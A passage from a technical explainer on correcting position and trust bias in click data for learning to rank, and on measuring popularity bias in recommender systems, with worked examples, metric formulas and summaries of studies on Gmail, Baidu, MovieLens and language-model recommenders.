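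The trust formula also gave higher examination probabilities at low ranks than the position-based model did, because it treats part of the fall in clicks from rank to rank as a loss of trust rather than inattention. It predicted clicks in the second week better on all three datasets, improving the log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) by 3.2% to 4.8%.

The estimates have two weaknesses. A document counts as irrelevant when the model predicts that it is, because nobody judged relevance directly. If Gmail's ranker put a message first for a good reason that the model missed, clicks on that message will look like trust. The researchers also dropped every search that ended without a click. This raises the click rate at every rank, so the probability of clicking an irrelevant document across all Gmail searches is probably lower than estimated.

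An ordinary shuffle can't replace these estimates because it gives only one average click rate per rank, and the trust formula has two unknowns per rank. But a shuffle would be enough if people had also judged the relevance of some of the items. At each rank, the click rate of items judged irrelevant would estimate βₖ, and subtracting that rate from the click rate of items judged relevant would estimate αₖ.

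### The live test in Gmail

Agarwal and colleagues then used their estimates to train a new ranker. They multiplied each click's position weight by εₖ⁺/(εₖ⁺ + εₖ⁻), the probability that a clicked item is relevant if half of all items are relevant. They compared this ranker with two others that corrected only for position, one using examination probabilities from swaps of neighbouring results and one using expectation maximisation. The test ran for several weeks in August 2018, with about 100 million queries for each ranker.

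| Correction used in training | Searches with a click | Average score by rank of click |
|---|---|---|
| Position only, from swaps | baseline | baseline |
| Position only, from ordinary logs | +0.26% (±0.40) | +0.25% (±0.39) |
| Position and trust | +0.33% (±0.28) | +0.33% (±0.29) |

The gain of 0.33% over the swap-based correction is statistically significant. The lead over the other position-only ranker is less than 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance even with this much data. All three rankers corrected for position, so the test doesn't show how much any of them improved on uncorrected clicks.

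The gain may also come from more stable training. The trust correction gives clicks at low ranks much smaller weights than position-only corrections do, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this made training more stable. Clipping the weights has the same effect without modelling trust, so a comparison with a clipped position-only ranker would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Two equally relevant items, at ranks 1 and 3

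In the following example, two items both have relevance 0.5, and the service always shows one first and the other third. Users examine the item at position k with probability 1/k. They click an examined item with probability 1 − (k + 1)/100 if it is relevant and 0.35/k if it is irrelevant. Vardasbi and colleagues used these probabilities in a simulation, choosing the shape of the trust curves to resemble Google's estimates. They did not measure the 0.35, which is one of two trust levels they tried.

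| | Rank 1 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination probability (θ) | 1 | 0.333 |
| Click probability, examined and relevant (ε⁺) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Click probability, examined and irrelevant (ε⁻) | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| Expected clicks per 1,000 displays | 665 | 179 |
| Relevance after the position-only correction | 0.665 | 0.538 |

For rank 1, the click probability is 1 × (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5) = 0.665. For rank 3, it is 0.333 × (0.96 × 0.5 + 0.117 × 0.5) = 0.179. Before any correction, the item at rank 1 gets 3.7 times as many clicks as the item at rank 3. Dividing by the examination probabilities removes most of this gap, but the item at rank 1 still appears 24% more relevant than the equally relevant item at rank 3.

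### Why no set of weights removes trust bias

Vardasbi and colleagues proved that inverse propensity scoring can't correct clicks for both position and trust, except in one special case. Joachims and colleagues had expected that it could, given a suitable click model, and the Gmail correction was an attempt to do so.

Correct weights must give equally relevant items the same expected score wherever they appear. So the weight at rank 3 divided by the weight at rank 1 must equal the click probability at rank 1 divided by the click probability at rank 3. In the example, that ratio depends on how relevant the items are.

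| Relevance of both items | Click probability at rank 1 | Click probability at rank 3 | Relative weight needed at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.039 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.179 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.320 | 3.1 |

An analyst who sets the relative weight to 3.7 will treat two half-relevant items equally but rank two irrelevant items in the order the service showed them. To choose the right weight, the analyst would need to already know the items' relevance, which they are trying to estimate from the clicks.

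The required weight is the same at every level of relevance only when trust changes both click probabilities by the same proportion, so that ε₁⁺/ε₃⁺ = ε₁⁻/ε₃⁻. In the example, these ratios are 1.02 and 3. Vardasbi and colleagues argue that real services will almost never meet this condition.

The weights from the Gmail test assume that half of all items are relevant. In this example, they therefore score items of relevance 0.5 almost correctly, at 0.49 for rank 1 and 0.48 for rank 3. But two useless items get 0.26 at rank 1 and 0.10 at rank 3, so the top one still benefits from its position. Two items that everyone finds relevant get 0.72 and 0.86, which puts the top one at a disadvantage.

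### Subtract, then divide

Since the click probability is αₖγ + βₖ, the analyst can recover γ by subtracting βₖ and dividing by αₖ. Vardasbi and colleagues call this the affine estimator, after the mathematical term for multiplying by one number and adding another. Each display gets the score

(c − βₖ)/αₖ

and its expected value is (αₖγ + βₖ − βₖ)/αₖ = γ. In the example:

1. At rank 1, α = 1 × (0.98 − 0.35) = 0.63 and β = 0.35, so the estimate is (0.665 − 0.35)/0.63 = 0.5.
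2. At rank 3, α = 0.333 × (0.96 − 0.117) = 0.281 and β = 0.039, so the estimate is (0.179 − 0.039)/0.281 = 0.5.

Both items' estimates now match their true relevance. Unlike inverse propensity scoring, this correction lowers an item's score when it is displayed without being clicked. At rank 1, each click adds 1.03 and each display without a click subtracts 0.56. At rank 3, a click adds 3.42 and a display without one subtracts only 0.14. An item at rank 1 needs regular clicks to keep its score, because even a useless item would get some there.

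The estimates are less precise than those from the position-only correction. With 1,000 displays, the standard error rises from 0.015 to 0.024 at rank 1 and from 0.036 to 0.043 at rank 3.

The estimator is also sensitive to the assumed level of trust. At the other trust level that Vardasbi and colleagues simulated, users click 65% of the irrelevant items they examine at rank 1. An analyst who assumed 0.65 when the truth was 0.35 would estimate the first item's relevance as (0.665 − 0.65)/0.33 = 0.05, one tenth of its true value. That error is much larger than the error from ignoring trust, so it isn't safe to correct a ranking using a guess about trust.

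The estimator requires only the click rates of relevant and irrelevant items at each rank, which are αₖ + βₖ and βₖ, so the analyst doesn't have to separate trust from examination. In the simulations, estimating β accurately seemed to matter more than estimating α accurately. Multiplying every α by the same wrong factor scales all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged.

Vardasbi and colleagues simulated up to eight million clicks on data from Yahoo and Microsoft. With more than a million clicks, the affine estimator trained better rankers than the position-only weights or the Gmail weights. With fewer, it was about as good or slightly worse. Its rankers came close to the best possible one when attention fell off moderately down the page, but not when it fell off very steeply, even with eight million clicks. The simulated users clicked according to the formula that the estimator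 assumes, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real users behave this way.

### Mixed results on Baidu's search logs

Baidu, a Chinese search engine, has released records of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and experts' relevance ratings for about 397,000 pairs of queries and documents. Most earlier corrections had been tested only on simulated clicks. The team that released the data tried four corrections for position, and none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

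In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected that the original experiment was at fault. In that experiment, random ordering had scored higher than every ranker. One correction had used examination probabilities copied from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box of related searches. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the examination probabilities in four ways that broadly agreed, and trained new rankers on 1.8 million sessions.

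The researchers scored each ranking by its discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the experts' ratings of the first ten results, with less weight for lower ranks. The table shows the scores for rankers that used the researchers' own language model to represent the text.

| How the ranker learned from clicks | No correction | With position corrections |
|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44, 7.64 and 7.66 |
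| Whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 and 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, which compares pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

Random order scored 6.69. The learning method made a much larger difference than any correction. When rankers learned from one result at a time, inverse propensity scoring made them significantly worse. When they learned from whole lists, dual learning produced a statistically significant but very small gain.

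The corrections had larger effects, some good and some bad, when Hager and colleagues used them to train the language model itself. For models that learned from one result at a time, a two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, and inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.30. The best of the six models learned from whole lists of uncorrected clicks and scored 8.48. Inverse propensity scoring lowered that to 7.45, and dual learning to 7.80.

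The same corrections did improve click predictions. For rankers that learned from one result at a time, they reduced prediction error by about 3% to 8%. So Baidu's users do have a position bias, and the corrections captured some of it, but they did not bring the rankings closer to the experts' ratings.

Perhaps the users and the experts wanted different things. An expert reads a query without knowing who typed it or what they had already searched for. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every ranker trained on clicks. When Hager and colleagues trained a ranker on clicks with the BM25 score among its inputs, it performed worse than BM25 alone. That is hard to explain if clicks and ratings measure the same thing.

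The two sets of data also differ. The clicks come from the first page of results, while the experts rated documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably poor. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appear in the training data. Baidu's ranker was probably strong too, which leaves less to learn from clicks on its results. Joachims and colleagues had an easier task, because they were trying to beat a hand-tuned ranker, and they let users decide which results were better.

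Hager and colleagues tested only corrections for position, so their results don't show whether a trust correction would have helped. They doubt that more complicated user behaviour explains the failure, because in earlier simulations position corrections still improved rankings when users also had other biases.

An auditor can use a small random swap test to check whether an item's estimated relevance stays the same when the item moves. A ranker's score on expert ratings doesn't measure this.

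### Corrections proposed in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods avoid estimating examination probabilities. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2025) first predicts each item's old rank from its features. The difference between the actual and predicted rank reflects whatever else influenced the old ranker, such as chance or information missing from the features. The method then multiplies this difference by each feature's deviation from its average and adds the products to the click model's inputs. This addresses the problem of an old ranker that used information the new model lacks.

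The method works only if the old rank is harder to predict for some kinds of items than for others, for example because rankings of new items are more erratic. Islam and colleagues found this pattern in common research datasets. They report that the method ranked items better than existing position corrections did on those datasets and on real industrial data.

*Isotonic Layer* (Cheng and Tao, 2026) describes a correction used at LinkedIn that learns a separate curve for each position. One part of the model estimates relevance, and another converts that estimate into a click probability, using the curve for the position where the item appeared. The curve can have almost any shape as long as it never falls as relevance rises. As with other two-tower models, LinkedIn uses only the relevance part after training.

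Such curves could in principle account for trust, because αₖγ + βₖ also rises with relevance. But if items rarely change position, the model has difficulty separating an item's quality from the effect of its position, as two-tower models usually do. Cheng and Tao report significant improvements in live tests at LinkedIn. Those tests measure the whole system's performance, which can improve even if the estimated effect of position is wrong.

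Gong and colleagues model position and trust as separate paths by which bias can reach the relevance scores, and penalize the ranker during training for any information that leaks along either path. On Yahoo's data with simulated position and trust bias, their method scored 0.740 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.715 for dual learning. Dual learning corrects only for position, so Vardasbi and colleagues' proof implied that it would fall short here. With position bias alone, the new method's lead over the best alternative on the same data was much smaller, at 0.756 to 0.751. Its estimates of examination probabilities were still off by 0.237 on average, hardly better than dual learning's 0.248. An auditor who needs those probabilities, for example to calculate exposure, shouldn't take them from a method just because it ranks well.

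Researchers also differ on what to do with searches that end without a click. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) leaves them out of Baidu's data, as Agarwal and colleagues did with Gmail's. Hager and colleagues kept them, because a model needs them to predict click probabilities accurately. Only 46.6% of sessions in their sample of Baidu's data contained a click, so leaving out the rest would discard more than half of the sample.

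Almost all of these methods produce a single number for each rank and item, without indicating its uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead train a model to output a probability distribution over plausible values for every examination probability and every item's relevance. In their experiments, the distributions reflected uncertainty about items the model had not seen before. But they acknowledge that, in theory, the model can fit the clicks best by shrinking each distribution to a single point, so they treat the spread as a useful approximation of uncertainty, not an exact measure.

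A simpler check is to draw many random samples of users from the log, repeat the whole correction on each, and see how much an item's score changes. This shows the error due to limited data, but every sample uses the same click model, so an error in that model can make all the scores wrong even when they agree closely.

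## Measuring popularity bias

Even after correcting clicks for position and trust, an analyst needs a baseline to judge whether the recommender favours popular items, and a different baseline can reverse the answer.

### Three baselines for one recommender

Suppose a film service has 1,000 films, of which 100 are hits. The hits account for 50% of viewings and fill 40% of every user's recommendations.

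| Baseline | Share of hits it implies | Verdict on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of all films | 10% | Far too many hits |
| Popularity already in the data | 50% | Too few hits |
| Taste of a viewer whose history is 20% hits | 20% | Too many hits |
| Taste of a viewer whose history is 80% hits | 80% | Too few hits |

The right baseline depends on who might be harmed. A baseline of equal treatment matters to a film-maker who wants a chance of being seen, but it doesn't account for the possibility that popular films are better. Comparing recommendations with the viewing data shows whether the algorithm adds to existing inequality, and comparing them with a user's history shows whether they suit that person. Both comparisons use past viewings as the standard, although earlier recommendations influenced those viewings.

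The conflict also appears in real data. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, tested a program that picks films at random and so satisfies the equal-treatment baseline. Its picks were far too obscure for users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. By geometric mean, the typical film it chose had about 2% as many ratings as the typical film in users' histories.

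Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, adjusted a recommender of places in Tokyo to show every user less popular ones. The average log popularity of its recommendations fell by 22%, but they suited individual users less well, as the mismatch with users' own histories rose by 143%.

### The main measures

In the formulas below, φ(i) is the popularity of item i, the share of users in the training data who have rated, played or bought it. Some papers use the number of users or ratings instead. Lᵤ is the list for user u, U is the set of users and I is the catalogue.

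The simplest measure is the average popularity of the recommendations:

average popularity = (1/|U|) Σᵤ [Σ φ(i) / |Lᵤ|], where the inner sum covers the items in Lᵤ

A low value doesn't guarantee variety. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues point out in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) that a service could get a low value by recommending the same few obscure items to everyone.

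Another measure is the share of recommendations that go to little-known items, often called the long tail. If T is the set of such items,

tail share = (1/|U|) Σᵤ |Lᵤ ∩ T| / |Lᵤ|

Catalogue coverage is the proportion of items that appear in at least one user's list:

coverage = |∪ᵤ Lᵤ| / |I|

Coverage counts an item that one user sees the same as an item that every user sees. The Gini coefficient takes frequency into account. If r₁ to rₙ are the numbers of times the service recommended each of its n items, sorted from lowest to highest, then

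Gini = Σₖ (2k − n − 1)rₖ / (n Σₖ rₖ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every film gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when one film in a large catalogue gets them all. For four films with 0, 0, 2 and 8 recommendations, it is (2 + 3 × 8)/(4 × 10) = 0.65. Published figures aren't always comparable. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) report 1 minus the coefficient in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, so a higher value means a more equal spread. The formula printed in the 2021 paper by Abdollahpouri and colleagues starts with a stray "1 −", so it gives 1 for perfect equality. An analyst can catch such errors by testing the code on equal counts, which should give 0.

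None of these measures uses an individual's taste. Popularity lift does, by comparing the average popularity of a user's recommendations with that of the items in the user's profile:

lift = (average φ in recommendations − average φ in profile) / average φ in profile

User popularity deviation compares the whole mix instead of the average. It sorts items into popular, middling and little-known groups, and measures the distance between each group's share of the profile (p) and its share of the recommendations (q). The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

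distance = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

If a user's profile is 30% popular items, 20% middling and 50% little-known, and the recommendations are 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance between the two mixes is 0.32. The distance ranges from 0 when the mixes are identical to 1 when they have no group in common.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues used several of these measures to compare ways of adjusting a film recommender. The table shows the original system and two adjusted versions with similar precision to each other. Lower is better in every column except coverage.

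| Version | Average popularity | Coverage | Gini | User popularity deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.885 | 0.368 |
| Adjusted to spread recommendations over more films | 0.167 | 0.519 | 0.623 | 0.302 |
| Adjusted to match each user's mix | 0.171 | 0.281 | 0.831 | 0.152 |

The version that spread recommendations scores best on the measures that don't account for individual taste, but it deviates from users' profiles twice as much as the version that matched those profiles. Its coverage is also less impressive than it seems, because it recommended many films only a few times each.

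### Popularity lift for two users

Lift can differ between users of the same service. On average, 10% of users have watched each film in Ana's profile, so the profile's average popularity is 0.10. Her recommendations average 0.25. Ben's profile averages 0.30 and his recommendations average 0.36.

- Ana's lift is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.10 = 150%.
- Ben's lift is (0.36 − 0.30)/0.30 = 20%.

Ben's recommendations are more popular than Ana's, but hers are much further from what she usually watches. The average popularity of all the recommendations, 0.305, does not show this difference.

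Averaging the users' lifts gives 85%, but averaging their profiles (0.20) and recommendations (0.305) first and then calculating the lift gives 52.5%. Both methods are in use, so a report should state which one it applied.

Niche users can have a large lift even if the algorithm doesn't single them out. If the service showed Ana and Ben the same list with an average popularity of 0.40, her lift would be 300% and his 33%, because the items in her profile are less popular on average. The gap shows that the service has failed to adapt to Ana's taste.

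### Niche and mainstream film viewers

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, examined whether real recommenders fail in this way. They used about a million MovieLens ratings of some 3,900 films by 6,040 users, and called a film popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. The fifth of users whose profiles had the lowest share of popular films formed the niche group, and more than half of the films in their profiles were unpopular. The fifth with the highest share formed the blockbuster group, whose profiles averaged more than 85% popular films. The remaining users formed the diverse group.

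The researchers trained four algorithms on 80% of the ratings and gave each user ten recommendations. Two look for similar users or similar films. The other two, SVD++ and biased matrix factorization, predict ratings from a short list of numbers describing each user and film. The researchers tuned all four to a precision of about 0.1 so that differences in popularity wouldn't simply reflect differences in accuracy.

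In every user group, all four algorithms recommended a higher share of popular films than users had in their profiles, and this lift was always largest for the niche group. The algorithm based on similar films had the greatest lift, while SVD++ stayed closest to users' profiles. Niche users had also rated more films on average than the other groups, so they received the least suitable recommendations despite giving the service the most information about themselves.

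Part of this gap follows from how lift works, as with Ana and Ben, but a recommender that predicted users' tastes well could have avoided it. The experiment compared the popularity of films, not users' opinions of them, so it doesn't show that niche users disliked what they got.

### Music, anime and books

*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019) repeated the experiment with 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm and 352,805 artists. It found that all six algorithms it tested recommended artists more often the more popular they were.

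*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together results for music, film and anime. Each dataset has 3,000 users, split into three groups of 1,000 by how much they favor popular items. The table gives popularity lift for an algorithm based on similar users and for a form of matrix factorization.

| Data and algorithm | Low interest in popular items | Medium | High |
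|---|---|---|---|
| Film, similar users | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| Film, matrix factorization | 57% | 37% | 22% |
| Anime, similar users | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Anime, matrix factorization | 87% | 35% | 13% |
| Music, similar users | 52% | 82% | 80% |
| Music, matrix factorization | 10% | 17% | 33% |

Film and anime match the 2019 result, but in music the users with the least interest in popular artists had the lowest lift. Kowald attributes this to repeated listening. Most people watch a film once or a few times but may play one artist hundreds of times. Popularity lift counts that artist only once, so a listener who plays a star 500 times and 50 obscure artists once each will look like a niche listener. Kowald proposes weighting each artist by the number of plays, but has not yet tested this.

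The users with low interest in popular items also got the least accurate rating predictions in all three datasets. The differences were statistically significant but not always large. When the algorithm based on similar users predicted film ratings, the average error on a five-star scale was 0.80 stars for this group and 0.72 for the group with the highest interest. The mix of genres in the low-interest group's recommendations was also furthest from the mix in their profiles.

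Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing popularity bias in recommendation*, investigated why the original film study and its replications in music and books reached different results. They varied several aspects of the experiments, including how the researchers grouped users. Each affected the results to some degree, but much of the disagreement came from the evaluation strategy, which includes the choice of which items the program may recommend.

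The settings of a single algorithm can matter just as much. In *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024) took a real record of which people had rated which books and replaced the ratings with five artificial sets. Popular books generally got high ratings in one set and low ratings in another, and in a third the ratings were random. They then ran five versions of the algorithm that bases its recommendations on similar users. Popularity lift ranged from −36% to +632%.

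The direction of the bias could depend on the software package. When people rated popular books poorly, LensKit's default settings gave a lift of −36%, while Cornac gave +152%. LensKit by default ignores users whose tastes are opposed to yours, but Cornac treats their dislikes as a reason to recommend a book to you, so popular books that nearly everyone disliked still reached the top of the list.

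Another setting controls how many similar users must have rated a book before the program considers it. With random ratings, raising the minimum from one to two changed the lift under LensKit from −13% to +65%, because obscure books rarely have ratings from two similar users. Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in a later version of the study that added three real datasets. A claim that an algorithm "has popularity bias" should therefore include the data and settings used.

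### Whether the measures capture the bias

Schirmer and colleagues examined these measures using measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences in which researchers precisely define a vague idea such as popularity bias, choose a formula to represent it, and check whether the formula fits the definition. Schirmer and colleagues found that the literature mixes three definitions: how popular the recommendations are overall, how concentrated they are on a few items, and how far they differ from a user's history. A researcher can show progress on one without improving another, as in the Tokyo example.

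For the definition based on users' histories, they ask whether a measure covers every aspect of the difference, allows comparisons between datasets, and stays stable when one item changes. They propose a measure of their own, the popularity calibration error. For several fractions τ, the analyst finds the popularity below which that fraction of the recommendations fall, and then calculates τ̂, the fraction of the user's history at or below the same popularity. With m fractions,

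calibration error = (1/m) Σ (τ − τ̂)²

Suppose half of Ana's recommendations have a popularity below 0.2, compared with 80% of the items in her history. At τ = 0.5, the squared difference is (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Property | Popularity lift | Log popularity difference | User popularity deviation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes too popular from too obscure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
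| Reflects small differences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reflects the spread of popularity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Comparable across datasets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stable when one very popular item changes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Squaring the differences removes the direction of the bias from the calibration error, so Schirmer and colleagues also plot τ̂ against τ. A curve above the diagonal means the recommendations are too popular.

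Lichtenberg and colleagues introduced the log popularity difference, which takes the average log popularity of the recommended items and subtracts the average log popularity of the items in the user's profile. They used logarithms partly because a few blockbusters can dominate an ordinary average. When they averaged the popularity of a growing sample of MovieLens films, the average jumped as soon as the sample included the most popular film.

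Lift also gives more weight to increases in popularity than to proportionally equal decreases. If one user's recommendations are twice as popular as their profile and another's are half as popular, the lifts are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. The log differences are +0.69 and −0.69, which average zero. The two measures ranked recommenders very similarly in Lichtenberg and colleagues' experiments, so the choice between them matters more for reporting the size of the bias than for finding the least biased system.

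Schirmer and colleagues' objection that log differences aren't comparable across datasets seems too strong. If every item's count doubles, both averages rise by the same amount and the difference doesn't change. The objection holds when popularity is more unequal in one dataset than in another, but popularity lift has that problem too.

Most surprisingly, they found that a recommender that predicts the next item from the order of a user's past choices mostly suggested items slightly less popular than those in users' histories. They tested it on two MovieLens datasets and a beer-rating site. Abdollahpouri and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019 on one of these datasets, the collection of a million ratings. The two studies used different algorithms and list lengths. A list of 100 films, as in the 2026 experiments, has to reach further into the catalogue than a list of ten. An auditor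 should therefore measure the lists that users actually see.

Matching a user's history perfectly may not be the best goal either. In a music study, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues found that promoting less popular items made recommendations less familiar without reducing satisfaction. The unfamiliar items gave listeners a sense of discovery, which could make them more satisfied.

### Recommenders built on language models

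A language model can recommend films using what it learned from text during training, without data on other users. People write more about famous films, so the model might favour them. Lichtenberg and colleagues gave four models the viewing histories of MovieLens users and asked for ten films per user. The table converts their log differences in popularity into ratios, so 1.5 means that the typical recommendation was 50% more popular than the typical film in the user's history. They measure accuracy by the hit rate for lists of ten.

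| Recommender | Popularity relative to history | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 4.3 | 0.014 |
| Similar films | 2.6 | 0.282 |
| Similar users | 1.9 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.054 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had less popularity bias than the conventional methods but were much less accurate. Telling GPT-4 to avoid mainstream blockbusters lowered the ratio to 0.4 and the hit rate to 0.005. Asking it to match the popularity of what the user had watched made little difference.

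Di Palma and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with conventional recommenders for books, music and film. GPT-4's recommendations were much less popular than a list of bestsellers in all three. For books, whether GPT-4 showed more popularity bias than RP3β, the most accurate of the recommenders based on other users' choices, depended on the measure. GPT-4's recommendations were less popular on average (40 interactions per book, compared with 44 for RP3β), but a smaller share of them were little-known books (24%, compared with 33%).

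Both experiments could have measured the models inaccurately. The researchers couldn't score suggested titles missing from their datasets, and these may include the most obscure ones. The models may also have seen the test data during training. Di Palma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 reproduced about 81% of a MovieLens dataset from memory.

These models are now several generations old, but *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) still found popularity bias in a broader benchmark. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and reports that they tend to choose popular options over less popular correct ones. Those questions have right answers, so the result may not carry over to recommendations, where tastes differ.

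When a language model makes the recommendations, the measured bias also depends on how popularity is defined. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgements of popularity follow how often things appear in their training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia-based measures. A cult film that people discuss constantly online may have few viewers on a particular service. Judged by the service's viewing counts, a model that recommends the film would seem to be choosing something obscure, even though the film appeared often in its training text.

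### Test data, cut-offs and averages

Researchers usually train a recommender on part of the data and test it on the rest. They should measure popularity in the training data, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) does. Counts from the test data include information the recommender didn't have, and they are unreliable for items with few ratings. If the test set is a random fifth of the ratings, an item with four ratings has a 41% chance of not appearing in it.

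Even with the right counts, a test can favor popular items. *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that when the data is split at random, the items with the most training data also have the most test data. A program that recommends bestsellers will therefore score many hits, while a good but obscure suggestion counts as an error if the user never came across it.

The boundary between popular and little-known items is often arbitrary. In 2019, Abdollahpouri and colleagues counted the top 20% of films in the MovieLens data as popular, about 740 films. In 2021, Abdollahpouri and colleagues used the same data but counted only the most popular films that together received about 20% of all ratings, roughly 111 films. A list of films ranked between 200th and 700th by popularity would contain only popular films under the 2019 rule and none under the 2021 rule. *The Mental World of Large Language Models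 in Recommendation* instead splits items at the average frequency, which a few bestsellers can raise considerably.

Some datasets can't support fine distinctions in popularity. In a version of the Last.fm data, about two-thirds of the artists appear in only one user's profile, according to *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022). Any ranking of these artists by popularity is arbitrary, so it is safer to report results for several cut-offs or use a measure that doesn't need one.

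Averages can hide which users are served worst. In the 2021 film experiments, two adjusted systems had almost the same average deviation from users' profiles (0.308 and 0.302), but the first suited blockbuster viewers better and the second suited niche viewers better. With lift, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the value may be near zero even when the recommendations suit nobody.

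The results also depend on how users are grouped. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no correlation between users' taste for popular films and their taste for popular genres, so someone who watches the best-known documentaries could be mainstream by one grouping and niche by the other. Grouping by taste can also miss differences between men and women or between age groups. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson describe earlier research that found the usefulness of recommendations differed significantly by gender in two datasets and by age in one. An auditor with gender or age data should calculate accuracy and lift separately for each group and report each group's size, since a small group's results may be mostly noise.

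## Separating popularity from quality and from position

Popularity lift can show that a service recommends popular songs too often, but not why those songs became popular. A song may have a million plays because people like it, because listeners copy one another, or because the service has shown it to more people. The log records a play the same way in all three cases. The feedback loop between plays and placement makes the causes harder to separate over time.

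### Eight versions of the same music chart

One way to separate quality from copying is to offer the same songs to several separate groups of listeners and compare which songs become popular in each. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music site to do this. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them American teenagers and young adults, who could listen to the songs and download any they liked.

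In each of two experiments, a randomly chosen fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads served as the measure of quality, because they didn't know what others had chosen. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

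In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a different random order, so position could not favour any of them. Downloads were still more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues recorded only about 830 downloads per world, or 17 per song, so a few early downloads could noticeably change a song's count.

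In the second experiment, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Success became more unequal and harder to predict than in the first experiment. Sorting probably contributed, but the layout had also changed from three columns to one, and the proportion of women had risen from 36% to 74%. The design also lacked one group that would have helped to separate position from copying:

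| | Download counts hidden | Download counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Independent group, both experiments | Eight worlds, first experiment |
| Most downloaded first | Nobody | Eight worlds, second experiment |

Without that group, we can't tell how much of the extra inequality came from people looking at the top of the column and how much came from popularity being easier to see.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

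### Answers with made-up scores

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) also varied the number of options. They paid online workers to choose the best answer to questions about English from the Stack Exchange website. Each worker saw either two or eight answers in random order. For 270 workers, the answers had no scores. Another 228 saw a score beside each answer and read that it showed how many people had chosen that answer. In fact, the researchers had generated the scores at random and always gave the highest to the top answer.

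With eight answers and no scores, workers favoured the first few, so position bias doesn't depend on visible popularity. With two answers and no scores, they favoured the last one, which the researchers could not explain. When scores were visible, workers favoured the first answer whether there were two or eight, and the top half of the list received 58% of choices with two answers and 68% with eight. But among answers in the same position, a higher score made no statistically significant difference. Workers seem to have responded to the list being in order of score rather than to the size of the scores.

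This result may conflict less than it appears to with the first music experiment, where download counts mattered even in random positions. The main experiment couldn't test whether a high score further down the list would attract workers, because the top answer always had the highest score. Burghardt and colleagues mention that scores also had little effect in initial work with both scores and positions randomized, but they give no figures. The tasks also differed. Workers could read every answer before choosing, while visitors to the music site had to decide what to play from little more than a title, and half of the visitors played no more than one song. Finally, download counts carried over from one participant to the next, so weak influences could add up, whereas each worker saw new scores.

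### How the causes connect

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For a ranked list that learns from clicks, the main arrows are these:

- Quality → clicks. People who look at a good item are more likely to want it.
- Popularity → clicks. People follow the crowd, which researchers call conformity.
- Popularity → rank → examination → clicks. The service puts popular items near the top, where more people look.
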